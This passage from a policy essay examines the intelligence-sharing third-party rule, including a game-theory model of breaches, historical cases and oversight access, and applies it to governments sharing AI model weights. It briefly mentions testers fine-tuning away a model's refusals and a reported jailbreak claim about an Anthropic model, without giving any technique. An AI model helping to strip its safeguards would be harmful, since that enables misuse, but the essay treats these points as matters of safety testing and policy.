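If service B shows service C the detonator report without asking, service A has no obvious court to complain to. Mund's *Legalizing Intelligence Sharing* (2019) notes that many sharing agreements do not even claim to be legally binding. But A can stop sending B reports, and this threat usually works. British agencies told the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary committee that oversees them, that services around the world respect one another's conditions because a service that ignored them might lose its partners' trust and receive no more intelligence (*Rendition*, 2007).

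### When does it pay to break the rule?

A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, shows when the threat is strong enough. Suppose B would make a one-off gain, g, by giving C the report, perhaps because C would return the favour. If A finds out, which happens with probability p, it never sends B anything again. B then loses v, the value to it of A's intelligence, in each later period.

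B cares less about losses that are further away. If δ (delta) is the weight B gives to the next period relative to the present one, losing v next period counts as δv today, losing it in the period after that counts as δ²v, and so on. The total is v·δ/(1−δ). Since A finds out only with probability p, B's expected loss is p times that total, and passing the report on does not pay if:

g ≤ p·v·δ/(1−δ)

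Suppose a period is a year, A's intelligence is worth 10 to B each year, δ is 0.9 and A has an even chance of finding out. The threshold is then 0.5 × 10 × 9 = 45. B will keep to the rule unless passing on this one report is worth more to it than four and a half years of A's intelligence.

If v is only 2, the threshold falls to 9. This could easily happen with an AI model. Reports go out of date, so B keeps needing new ones, but a model whose weights B already holds will still work after A cuts B off. B then has little to lose unless it expects A's next model to be much better. The value of p may also differ, since it would depend on whether A could trace a leaked copy of the weights.

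The length of the cut-off matters just as much. If A would relent after a year, B risks only 0.5 × 10 × 0.9 = 4.5, a tenth of the original figure. An eight-year cut-off raises the figure to about 26. *Intelligence Communities, Peer Constraints, and the Law* (Deeks, 2015) mentions an eight-year American ban on selling cluster munitions to Israel, imposed after Israel violated a secret agreement on how it could use them.

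### A breach and a leak in 2017

At a White House meeting in May 2017, President Trump told Russia's foreign minister and ambassador about an Islamic State plot. A foreign partner had supplied the intelligence under an arrangement so sensitive that American officials had kept the details from other allies. The partner had not given permission to share it with Russia, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump revealed highly classified information to Russian diplomats*.

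On Twitter, Trump defended his decision to share the intelligence with Russia. He claimed an "absolute right" to do so, gave humanitarian reasons, and said he wanted Russia to do more against Islamic State (Calfas 2017, *President Trump Says He Had Absolute Right to Share Intelligence With Russia*). He was probably right about American law, because a president can declassify almost anything, as Bangkok Post's *Trump said to expose ally's secrets to Russians* noted. But that power did not replace the consent of the partner, which the article described as a Middle Eastern ally, so the disclosure was a clear breach of the third-party rule.

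The model treats B as a single decision-maker, but here the American president and intelligence agencies had different interests. The agencies stood to lose the partner's reports, while the president wanted Russian help. A head of government may value the partner's future reports less than the agencies do, and will be in office for only a few of the later periods. A government can therefore break the rule even if its intelligence service is trustworthy.

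The breach became public because American officials talked to reporters. Otherwise, the ally might not have found out. The officials said the breach endangered the ally's cooperation, but these reports appeared within days of the news, too early to show whether the ally later shared less intelligence.

Later that month, after a bomb attack on a concert at the Manchester Arena, the New York Times published detailed forensic photographs of the scene. According to the German broadcaster DW, this was one of a string of leaks by American officials, and Britain stopped giving the United States information about the investigation on the Wednesday. Late the next day, Britain's top counterterrorism officer announced that sharing had resumed after "fresh assurances".

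This was a leak, since nothing suggests that the American government decided to give the photographs to a newspaper. That matters for enforcement because threatening to withhold intelligence can change a government's decision, but it affects an official who leaks only if the government then guards the material better or punishes people who talk. Britain seems to have wanted that kind of response, and it resumed sharing once it had the assurances.

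The halt was also short and covered only one investigation. Losing two days of police reports would hardly have deterred a government that wanted to pass on something valuable. The halt probably worked better as a public protest than as a punishment.

To punish a leak, an originator must also know who was responsible. Fortune's *Britain Police Stop Sharing Manchester Attack Information After Media Leaks* (2017) relayed a Financial Times report that images similar to the leaked ones were available on an encrypted database used by government explosives experts in about 20 countries allied with Britain. Suppose A notices every leak but can only guess which of 20 recipients was responsible. The chance that it punishes the right one is 0.05, and the threshold in the first example drops from 45 to 4.5. Britain had more than a random guess to go on when it blamed American officials, but identifying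 the leaker gets harder as the originator adds recipients.

### Will the originator carry out its threat?

If A cuts B off, A also loses whatever B was sending in return. B may therefore doubt that A would do so, especially if A is the weaker partner.

In November 2002, Britain's Security Service told American agencies about three men who were about to fly to The Gambia. Police had arrested the men at Gatwick airport and then released them. The Service asked the Americans to pass the information to the Gambian security services, with a caveat that prohibited "overt, covert or executive action", which covers arrests. The Gambians arrested the men when they landed. The United States later took two of them, Bisher al-Rawi and Jamil el-Banna, to Afghanistan and then to Guantánamo Bay, despite British protests.

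Britain had consented to the onward transfer, so any breach concerned the limit on use. The Intelligence and Security Committee could not establish why the Gambians made the arrests. The Gambians might have acted on a hunch or ignored the caveat, or the Americans might have failed to pass the caveat on or asked for the arrests themselves. The committee nevertheless concluded that the American agencies had disregarded the caveats, after honouring the system for 20 years. The uncertainty about the arrests shows how a condition can be lost when one recipient passes information to another, even if the originator agreed to the transfer.

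British agencies kept sharing intelligence with the United States but became more selective. The head of the Security Service told the committee it was "unimaginable" that Britain could stop sharing, because it depended so heavily on American intelligence. The foreign intelligence service, SIS, kept sending background material on terrorist groups. It treated careful internal review and a minister's approval as necessary for intelligence that could lead to a rendition (the transfer of a prisoner between countries outside the normal legal process). The committee found that British protests did not seem to have materially affected American strategy on rendition.

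Germany also withheld selectively. Deeks reports that in 2011 German officials gave the Americans the mobile phone number of a German citizen in Pakistan and the address of a café he often visited. The United States reportedly used the information to kill him in a drone strike. Germany's interior ministry then told the domestic intelligence service to stop supplying information that would let the Americans locate German citizens and use force against them. Deeks does not describe the strike as the breach of a caveat, but Germany's response is a good example of a threat that an originator can realistically carry out, because Germany withheld only the kind of information that had caused the problem and kept the rest of the relationship.

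Deeks argues more generally that intelligence services restrain one another through what she calls "peer constraints". An oversight committee can criticise a service, but a partner can also refuse to give it intelligence or let it use an airbase. These threats work best when the service badly needs the help, can't get it elsewhere and cares what the partner thinks of it. They also work better between states strongly committed to the rule of law. Informal promises can affect what services do even though they aren't legally binding, because the same services deal with each other repeatedly.

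Partners can sometimes constrain even a superpower, although one objection is that it can usually find another partner or do the job itself. Deeks describes a case that supports the objection. Britain worried that American intelligence flights from a British base in Cyprus were helping Lebanese authorities find militants whom they might mistreat, but the United States refused its repeated demands for full details. However, the CIA needed other countries to host its secret prisons, and a US Senate report that Deeks also cites found that pressure from governments or public revelations had forced the agency to move its prisoners out of all but one of the host countries.

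Most of Deeks's evidence concerns torture, detention and killing. It suggests that partners can enforce conditions on each other, but is only indirect evidence about how often they pass on reports. Deeks also acknowledges that secrecy makes it hard to judge how strong these constraints are.

States may comply mainly for reasons other than self-interest. Deeks draws on a theory of "acculturation", in which members of a group adopt its standards because they identify with it and feel pressure to conform. The effect is stronger in small groups. An intelligence officer who would be ashamed to show a partner's report to an outsider may never consider whether doing so would bring any benefit. If habits like this explain much of the compliance between close allies, a new consent rule for AI models would start without them and have to rely more on the threat of being cut off.

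### Using the veto as leverage

The rule also lets the originator stop its partners from passing its intelligence to a third party. In March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and formally blocked its allies from passing American intelligence to Kyiv, according to The Irish Times' *US cuts off intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025). United24 Media's *U.S. Blocks UK From Sharing American Intelligence Data With Ukraine* cites a Daily Mail report that all British intelligence agencies and military branches received explicit orders not to share it.

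Early accounts of the pause conflicted. Arise News' *US cuts off intelligence sharing with Ukraine, Britain's Financial Times reports* noted that an official in Kyiv had told Bloomberg that American intelligence was still arriving, but the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, spoke publicly of a pause. The United States reportedly kept giving Britain and other close allies intelligence on Russia and Ukraine, so these allies held material they could no longer pass on.

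As the originator, the United States was entitled to refuse, so the restriction itself did not breach the rule. If allies had been sharing the material with permission, as the order implies, Washington was withdrawing a standing consent. Ratcliffe gave an unusual reason, which was that Trump doubted President Zelensky's commitment to the peace process. Okrainec (2025), in *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration*, describes the pause as apparent pressure on Zelensky to accept a 30-day ceasefire with Russia, and dates its end to 11 March. Sharing resumed after Ukraine had agreed to the ceasefire, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

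Just Security's *What Just Happened* explains that governments usually pause sharing because they fear a partner cannot protect secrets or will misuse them. Earlier American administrations of both parties were careful not to use intelligence as a bargaining chip. The 2025 restriction on sharing with Ukraine was meant mainly to change Ukraine's policy and had little to do with protecting sources.

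Two officials told the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times) that allies with assets inside Ukraine would probably continue to pass on relevant American intelligence. They did not expect allies to share the time-sensitive intelligence that Ukraine needed for precision strikes on moving targets. Passing on any of it against American orders would have been a breach, but the officials' prediction does not show that any ally did so.

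Under the model, allies might have treated the two kinds of intelligence differently because sharing a general warning was less likely to be detected. A precise strike on a moving Russian vehicle could alert Washington that somebody had supplied the vehicle's location, whereas a general warning might have come from an ally's own sources. The gain from sharing was also unusually large for any ally that considered Ukraine's defence vital to its own security.

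Using the veto in this way can weaken the threat behind it, because B has less reason to protect its access to A's intelligence if it thinks A may cut it off however B behaves. Suppose B sees a one-in-ten chance each year that sharing will end for reasons unconnected with its own conduct. In the first example, this reduces the effective value of δ from 0.9 to 0.81 and the threshold from 45 to about 21, so B would break the rule for less than half the gain it previously required.

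Just Security warned that America's partners might respond to the pause by sharing less with Washington or by giving Ukraine American intelligence without permission. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* later reported that American cooperation with Ukraine had improved, but argued that Ukraine and its allies had learned that this cooperation "can be taken away at any time".

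In July 2025, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, ordered American agencies to stop sharing information about the Russia-Ukraine peace talks with the other Five Eyes countries, according to a CBS report described in The Kyiv Independent's *Trump's intelligence chief ordered halt to intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks*. The order did not involve the third-party rule, because it kept the information from the allies altogether, but it would have added to their doubts about future access.

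### How often do states break the rule?

There is no public figure for how often the rule is broken. Known breaches usually came to light because officials talked to journalists or an inquiry obtained the files, as in Britain's investigation of rendition and Canada's inquiry into the case of Maher Arar. If one service quietly passes a partner's report to another and both benefit, neither has a reason to reveal it. The number of reports that services exchange is also not public, so even a complete list of breaches would not give a rate.

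The services can't know the true figure either, because originators can record only the breaches they detect. British agencies may therefore have missed violations during the 20 years in which the United States was said to have honoured their caveats.

A low breach rate would also be hard to interpret, because originators decide what to send. Daniel Byman's *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, a 2025 report for the American think tank CSIS, criticises the American release system for putting security ahead of sharing. It draws on more than 35 interviews with current and former American and allied officials and experts. Officers face harsh penalties for mistakes, so they have a strong incentive to mark material NOFORN, which bars its release to foreigners. Larger groups tend to share less because every member has to worry about the security of the least trusted one.

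States have long withheld intelligence from partners they don't trust to protect it. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States restricted the signals intelligence they gave Australia because of its lax security, and much of the Australian cabinet did not see it. Suppose A has a thousand reports that would interest B but sends only the hundred least sensitive, and B passes on one of them. The breach rate is 1 per cent, but it covers only the reports A chose to send, so we can't tell from it what B would have done with the other nine hundred.

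Close allies also tolerate serious losses. Byman lists security failures in all five of the Five Eyes countries, including the Soviet spies known as the Cambridge Five in Britain and Aldrich Ames in the United States. In these cases individuals betrayed their governments, which had not chosen to share anything. The betrayals still compromised sources, but the alliance survived. Members that value each other's intelligence this highly have strong reasons both to follow the rule and to forgive a partner that breaks it.

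## Can courts and oversight bodies see what a foreign partner supplied?

In the examples so far, the outsider who wants service A's report has mostly been another intelligence service, but it can also be a judge in service B's country. Suppose police there arrest the man with the forty detonators, and it turns out he bought them for a quarry. He sues, and B tells the court that the grounds for the arrest are in a report it may not show without A's consent. If A refuses, a foreign service has decided what B's judges may learn about B's conduct.

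### The objection and the reply

Many critics regard this as the rule's worst feature. Privacy International's *Minimum safeguards on intelligence sharing required under international human rights law* (2018), a briefing for a UN counter-terrorism body, calls it "fundamentally detrimental to oversight" for overseers to need a foreign agency's consent to see information. In a 2015 recommendation reprinted in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, the Council of Europe warned that the rule could give foreign bodies "an effective veto" over democratic oversight.

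A refusal may also suit B. If the report would show that B ignored a warning about the informant's reliability, B has little reason to press A for consent. An outsider can't easily tell whether B asked sincerely.

The usual reply is that partners would send less intelligence if they expected others to read it. France made this argument as an intervener in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about British surveillance that the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2021. It argued that a receiving state must guarantee strict confidentiality in keeping with the third-party rule, because other states might otherwise refuse to transfer information (paragraph 480). The judgment attributes this argument only to "the Government", which is easy to misread as Britain, the defendant, but the previous paragraph makes clear that it means France.

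In the same case, a UN expert on freedom of expression argued that intelligence from abroad should meet the same standards as intelligence a state collects itself, since states could otherwise outsource surveillance to avoid their own laws. The court found violations in Britain's own bulk interception but none in its rules for receiving intelligence from foreign services. Neither finding settled whether oversight bodies count as third parties.

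France's argument is much stronger against publication than against inspection. If a newspaper publishes A's report, the firm that sold the detonators can read it. But if two hundred officials in B can already open the report, letting in six inspectors under the same secrecy laws adds only 3 per cent to the number of people who could leak it. A may worry less about a leak than about what the inspectors would conclude, for instance that A's information came from torture, but that reason for secrecy has little to do with protecting informants.

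The case of Maher Arar shows what an inquiry can find when it can read the files. In 2002, American officials detained Arar, a Syrian-born Canadian engineer, as he changed planes in New York. They sent him to Syria, where he was tortured and held for about a year. Canada set up a commission under Justice Dennis O'Connor, one of the judicial inquiries that Born and colleagues discuss. The commission found that Canada's federal police had given American agencies investigation files without caveats, and that some of the information wrongly portrayed Arar as an Islamic extremist. It concluded that the Americans had very likely relied on Canadian information when they removed him.

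Recipients sometimes ignore caveats, so one might not have saved Arar, but it would have given Canada grounds to object. The commission could establish all this because the police files were largely Canada's own. The United States declined to take part, so the commission could not question the American officials who made the decision. If Canada had misused an American report, Washington could have asked it to withhold the most important document in the inquiry.

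### Publication in an English court

Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was arrested in Pakistan in 2002 and later held at Guantánamo Bay. He wanted British documents to support his claim that he had confessed because he was tortured. English courts can order someone who became involved in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose information the victim needs. Lawyers call this a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1970s patent case.

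The High Court left seven short paragraphs out of the published version of its August 2008 judgment. They summarised what American officials had told Britain's Security Service about Mohamed's treatment, including deliberate sleep deprivation. The judges had read the material, and the government said Mohamed's lawyers had full access to it, so the remaining dispute was whether the public could see it. The Foreign Secretary argued that publication would infringe the "control principle", the British name for originator control.

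The High Court eventually decided to publish. According to the summary in the Court of Appeal's *Mohamed, R (on the application)* (2010), all three appeal judges upheld that decision. The court treated the control principle as important but not absolute, so judges had to weigh the likely harm to intelligence sharing against the public interest in open justice.

Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed, judges rule* (2010) quotes a Foreign Office spokesman, who said the English court would have sided with the government if an American judge, Gladys Kessler, had not effectively disclosed the same material two months earlier. The case therefore establishes that an English court has the final say on disclosure, but it is weak evidence that the court would publish a foreign partner's information that was still secret.

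The government nevertheless wanted a change in the law. The *Explanatory Notes* to the resulting legislation count at least nine attempts since 2008 to get sensitive government information, often intelligence from foreign partners, through Norwich Pharmacal applications. The government argued that these were harder to deal with than claims for damages, because it could settle a damages claim and keep the information secret, while the remedy in a Norwich Pharmacal application was disclosure itself.

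Section 17 of the UK Parliament's *Justice and Security Act 2013* now bars courts from making such orders for "sensitive information". This includes anything an intelligence service holds, anything that came from one, and anything "derived in whole or part" from such material. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Justice and Security Bill [HL]* called the definition very wide. Someone in Mohamed's position could no longer get the order, even if the foreign partner had no objection, because the ban also covers Britain's own secrets.

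For other civil cases, the UK Parliament created a closed material procedure. If the man with the detonators sued in an English court, the judge could read A's report, but the man and his lawyers could not. A special advocate, a lawyer appointed to represent his interests but not answerable to him, could also read it. The judge would have to consider giving the man a summary, but it could not contain anything that would damage national security, so he might lose without learning why. If the judge denied the government permission to withhold material and the government still refused to disclose it, the court could stop the government from relying on the points concerned or direct it to make concessions.

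The same Act gives Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee weaker rights than it gives the judge. A minister may withhold information that a foreign government supplied and does not want disclosed, but only if the minister also thinks national security requires it. A minister who depends on that partner's intelligence will probably not want to overrule the partner's objection.

### A parliamentary committee and an expert

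The German dispute over the NSA's search terms was about a legislature's access to them. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had used the terms to search traffic from an internet hub. After press reports that the operation had affected Germans and EU offices, the Bundestag, the German parliament, set up a committee of inquiry in March 2014. The government would not give the committee the lists of terms without American consent, so two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, took the government to court.

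The Bundesverfassungsgericht agreed with much of their case. It held that the committee's right to evidence covered the lists in principle, and that an agreement with a foreign state could not by itself limit that right, because such agreements rank below the constitution. It also said that the government could not ordinarily treat parliament as an outsider if both sides had proper safeguards for secrets.

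The government still won. It predicted that releasing the lists without American consent would seriously damage its cooperation with American intelligence, which it needed to prevent attacks. The court gives governments wide discretion in foreign policy, so it reviewed this prediction only lightly and found it reasonable. The evidence included the United States' announcement that there would be consequences if Germany released the lists.

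On this reasoning, the third-party rule had no legal force against parliament, but the originator's threat to retaliate gave the government a constitutional reason to follow the rule. An originator can therefore strengthen the case for secrecy in the recipient's courts by making a more alarming threat.

The court also gave weight to the government's offer of a substitute, an independent expert who read the lists and reported to the committee. The committee had drawn up a questionnaire and agreed the criteria with the expert. The public version of the report gave statistics on rejected search terms and described the kinds of targets, such as German embassies and EU institutions, without naming them. The court did not think the expert satisfied the committee's right to see the lists, but it thought the report prevented a complete gap in oversight. It considered the names themselves more a matter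 of general political interest. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the committee, told reporters he was disappointed, according to DW.

The G 10 Commission, a specialist body that reviews surveillance of private communications, had also failed to get the lists. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Beschluss des Zweiten Senats vom 20. September 2016* (2016) held that the commission was not the kind of body that could bring such a case. The Verfassungsblog article *Streit um NSA-Selektorenlisten* (2016) criticised the decision for weakening control of the executive. A right to inspect is much weaker if the inspector can't go to court when the government refuses.

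### Inspectors who are not third parties

Four years later, the court's other chamber took a different approach in a case about another kind of overseer. Journalists had challenged the law governing the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) held it unconstitutional. People under secret surveillance can rarely defend themselves in court, so independent oversight has to make up for this. The judges required one court-like body that could make binding decisions and another that could make random checks of the whole process.

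The court added that "oversight must not be obstructed by the third party rule". In its view, whether an overseer is a third party depends on how the state designs the body and what the services have agreed. Germany therefore had to make its new oversight bodies independent, bound to strict secrecy and separate from parliament. The government also had to change its agreements with foreign services so that these bodies no longer counted as third parties. Assurances that Germany had already given remained binding.

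The court cited Britain as evidence that oversight bodies can see this material without ending foreign cooperation. The tribunal that hears complaints about British intelligence agencies and the commissioner who inspects them have full access to the documents they need, and foreign partners still work with those agencies. This makes it less convincing to argue that such access would stop partners from sharing, although nobody outside the services knows whether partners withhold some reports because of it.

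Members of parliament gained much less. The court allowed the legislature to limit what the overseers tell parliament for secrecy reasons, provided the overseers can ultimately bring their criticism to parliament in abstract terms. The 2016 and 2020 rulings are compatible because the first concerned a political inquiry and the second a body that checks legality in secret.

In a draft law, the German government (Bundesregierung, 2020) accepted that surveillance and cooperation with foreign services were lawful only with independent oversight. The resulting law created an Independent Control Council to provide that oversight. The council can make the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, open its files, but has no power over whether the NSA keeps sending reports.

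Practice elsewhere in Europe was already mixed. In its 2017 survey, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency found that overseers were often treated as third parties and so could not assess data from foreign partners. Eight of the then 28 member states gave overseers some legal power over international intelligence sharing, three excluded independent oversight of it, and the other 17 had laws that were open to interpretation. These figures do not show how many overseers could read a partner's report, because an overseer may have the power to review cooperation in general and still be refused the documents.

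Most parliamentary committees, including those in Spain, France and Britain, lacked access to information from foreign services. But Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden did not treat the oversight body as a third party. FRA thought this could help cooperation, because effective oversight gives foreign partners some guarantee that the information they receive is reliable. Oversight bodies had also found a way to cooperate without exchanging secrets. In 2015, those from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland began a joint project in which each investigated its own country's handling of information on foreign terrorist fighters.

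The clearest change since then is in Germany. Across the EU, the 2023 update to *Surveillance by intelligence services* counted 18 expert oversight bodies, up from 16 in 2017, even though Britain had left. Some of the new bodies were set up after rulings by constitutional courts. The number of bodies is only a rough guide to how much foreign material they can see, since a new body may still need to ask the foreign service for permission.

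### Who could examine a shared model?

Suppose A's government gives B's government the weights of a frontier model. B's AI safety institute wants to test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor wants to know how the police have used it, a regulator wants to check whether it complies with B's laws, and a court is hearing the case of a man the police arrested because of the model's output.

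If the agreement copies the 1961 British-American wording, which restricts release only when the recipient is a third government, none of the four is a third party. But if it copies the wider rule that the German court described in 2016, A decides who is a third party and could shut out all four. The 2026 dispute over British testing of American models made the testers' position a practical concern.

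Testers would need permission to run the model as well as see it. If A supplied the model "for translating intercepted messages", asking it about pathogens would be use for another purpose, and even B's own intelligence staff would need A's consent to do that. Testers may also want to fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals, since this can reveal what someone who stole the model could do with it, but a ban on modification would rule out that test.

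A could also claim control over test results if the agreement treated everything derived from the model as the originator's, as the British definition of sensitive information does with derived material. A would have a motive to use that control if a test report found a serious flaw, particularly if the developer was selling the model to other customers.

A has legitimate worries about testers, but they differ from its worries about people who read intelligence reports. A judge can remember an informant's name, but a tester who works with a model on B's computers for a month can't memorize its billions of weights, so inspection need not create another copy of them. The tester could still leave with a method for getting around the model's safeguards, or with enough outputs to help train another model through distillation. Secrecy duties and limits on exporting outputs would address much of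 this risk.

Under hosted access, testers would depend on the provider, which could see which weaknesses they were looking for or give them a different version of the model from the one B's officials use.

### How a clause could admit them

The German ruling of 2020 suggests a simple solution, which is to settle in the agreement who is not a third party. A clause might read:

> The recipient includes its designated testing body, auditors, regulators and courts. These bodies may run, examine and modify the model as their functions require, on systems approved for the purpose and subject to equivalent secrecy duties. Their findings are not the originator's information. The originator may not withdraw this permission while the recipient continues to use the model.

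The first sentence gives these bodies standing consent, much as ORCON lets an originator approve readers in advance. The agreement should list them by name, because a phrase like "appropriate authorities" would let A argue later that the safety institute is not one. Private auditors would need separate rules, which could be modeled on the security clearances and foreign-ownership checks in the 1961 agreement's annex on contractors.

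The permission to modify the model should cover only test copies, which B should have to delete afterwards. For hosted access, the clause would also need to guarantee that testers get the same version and settings as B's officials.

Even if testers control their findings, some details would be too dangerous to publish, such as how to make the model design a pathogen. The agreement could give A a short period to request the removal of particular technical details, and let B's testing body make the final decision. Without a deadline, A could suppress the report by not answering.

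Courts need a further rule, because a fair trial may require more than a judge's private inspection. B could adopt something like the British closed procedure, with a special advocate who can question technical experts about the model. If A still refused to let the court examine the model, B should not be able to rely on its output against the man it arrested. This would also give B's police a reason to insist on court access before they use the model. For a parliamentary inquiry, B could offer an expert like the one in Germany, preferably with the power to run tests the committee chooses.

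The Arar case suggests that these terms should apply automatically to every copy. If an official had to remember to attach them, B's intelligence service might pass the model to the police without telling them that auditors had a right to examine it.

B would do best to settle all this before accepting the weights. Afterwards, it would be bound by whatever assurances it had given and would have to ask A for an exception. A might refuse the clause and keep the model, but B would then at least know beforehand that A wanted it to use a system B's own testers could not examine. Even if A agreed to the clause, it could still withhold its next model after an unwelcome audit, and the German case suggests that such a threat can influence the recipient's own courts.

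## Has a government already required consent for sharing AI models abroad?

The United States has twice required consent for sharing AI models abroad. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of certain AI models abroad, but it never enforced the rule. In June 2026 it ordered one company to get a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models over a network, and withdrew the order after 18 days. American officials have also made several less formal requests. None of these cases involved a government giving an ally a model's weights and then controlling what the ally did with them.

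### A rule for weights that nobody enforced

The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also added a control on model weights. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations to any other country, and Commerce would presume that it should refuse. According to the official abstract in the Federal Register, the control covers only certain closed-weight models (closed-weight means that the developer does not publish the weights).

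The licence requirement covered exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the same three terms appear in the orders of 2026. An export moves something from the United States to another country, a reexport moves it from there to a third country, and an in-country transfer moves it to someone else in the same foreign country.

If an American company had obtained a licence to send its model's weights to a British ministry, the ministry would have needed American permission to give a copy to France (a reexport) or to a British company (an in-country transfer). This requirement was very like the third-party rule. It was stricter on transfers within Britain than the 1961 British-American letters, which restrict only release to a third government. But the Commerce Department would have granted the permission, not the company that owned the model.

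The rule also covered some closed models made by foreign developers, because they were trained on chips produced with American technology. The third-party rule doesn't let one intelligence service control another's own reports just because they were typed on computers from the first service's country.

Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO, the congressional audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce formally rescinds it, which it had not done by May 2026. Many accounts nonetheless describe it as rescinded, including Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the later dispute. The rule is a useful example of how American officials would write a consent requirement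 for weights, but since Commerce never enforced it, it can't show whether recipients would have complied.

### The dispute over SK Telecom

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company withheld it from the public and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers did. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding approximately 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 it had started with (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

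One of the new members was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Shortly after the announcement, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so immediately. This account comes from a Wired investigation that AI News republished as *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026). Wired's sources said the government did not threaten export controls at that point.

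SK Telecom denies having ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* found that the company earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. But SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, received access to Mythos in the same expansion, and the reported request concerned only the phone company. If officials were worried about the whole group, they did not treat its companies consistently.

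Reports based on a Washington Post story, which relied on anonymous White House officials, also differ on how many organisations the government had cleared. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic showed the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add, and later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) adds that the administration had reviewed and approved the 111, and that Anthropic took several days to identify the others.

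The two groups, of 111 and 50, total 161, which is close to the "approximately 150" new members that Anthropic announced. The simplest explanation is that both groups belonged to the June expansion, and that the government had cleared about two thirds of it. The 50 extra organisations are unlikely to be the 50 original partners, because Anthropic had announced that group in April and officials could hardly have been surprised to learn of it weeks later.

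Gizmodo and Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* place SK Telecom among the extra 50, while Kim's wording could put it on the approved list. If it was on the list, Washington consented and then reversed its decision; otherwise, Anthropic admitted a foreign company without asking. Doing so may have annoyed officials, but Commerce had not yet told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

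In the third-party rule's terms, Anthropic was the originator and SK Telecom the recipient. The officials reportedly objected to SK Telecom's connections. They did not allege that it had passed anything on, and it had no weights to pass on. The closest precedent for that objection among the intelligence agreements is the foreign-ownership test in the 1961 annex on contractors.

### Eighteen days of export controls

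On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of the newer model Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News Times, quotes the letter's central order, which required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

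The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received the letter at 5:21 pm and had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The law firm Mayer Brown reports in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at such short notice. Americans therefore lost models that the order allowed them to use. A rule based on nationality requires the provider to know each user's nationality, which is hard with a product that anyone can sign up for. This would be easier between two governments, because B could give A a list of the officials who will use the model.

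Accounts of the government's reasons conflict. In Axios's *Scoop* (2026), an official said another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had got around the model's safeguards. The official said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems' defences. But according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Both accounts could be true if one part of the government approved the release and another objected.

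News reports identified the other company as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any jailbreak.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Export officials call this risk diversion, meaning that an item goes to an acceptable customer and ends up with someone else. The third-party rule addresses the same risk by letting the originator share with a recipient but forbidding that recipient to pass the material on. Lutnick instead stopped Anthropic from sharing with the first recipient at all, even if it was an ally. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, complained that the government was banning Britain along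 with everyone else (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The Commerce Department granted a partial exemption on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 organisations had been approved, all American, while foreign governments and companies still did not know when they would get access.

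This list worked much like a dissemination list for an ORCON document. Those on it could have the model without a new request, and everyone else needed permission. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Originators can also withdraw standing consent to share an intelligence report, but people who have already read it will still know what it said, whereas users of a hosted model lose access to it when consent is withdrawn.

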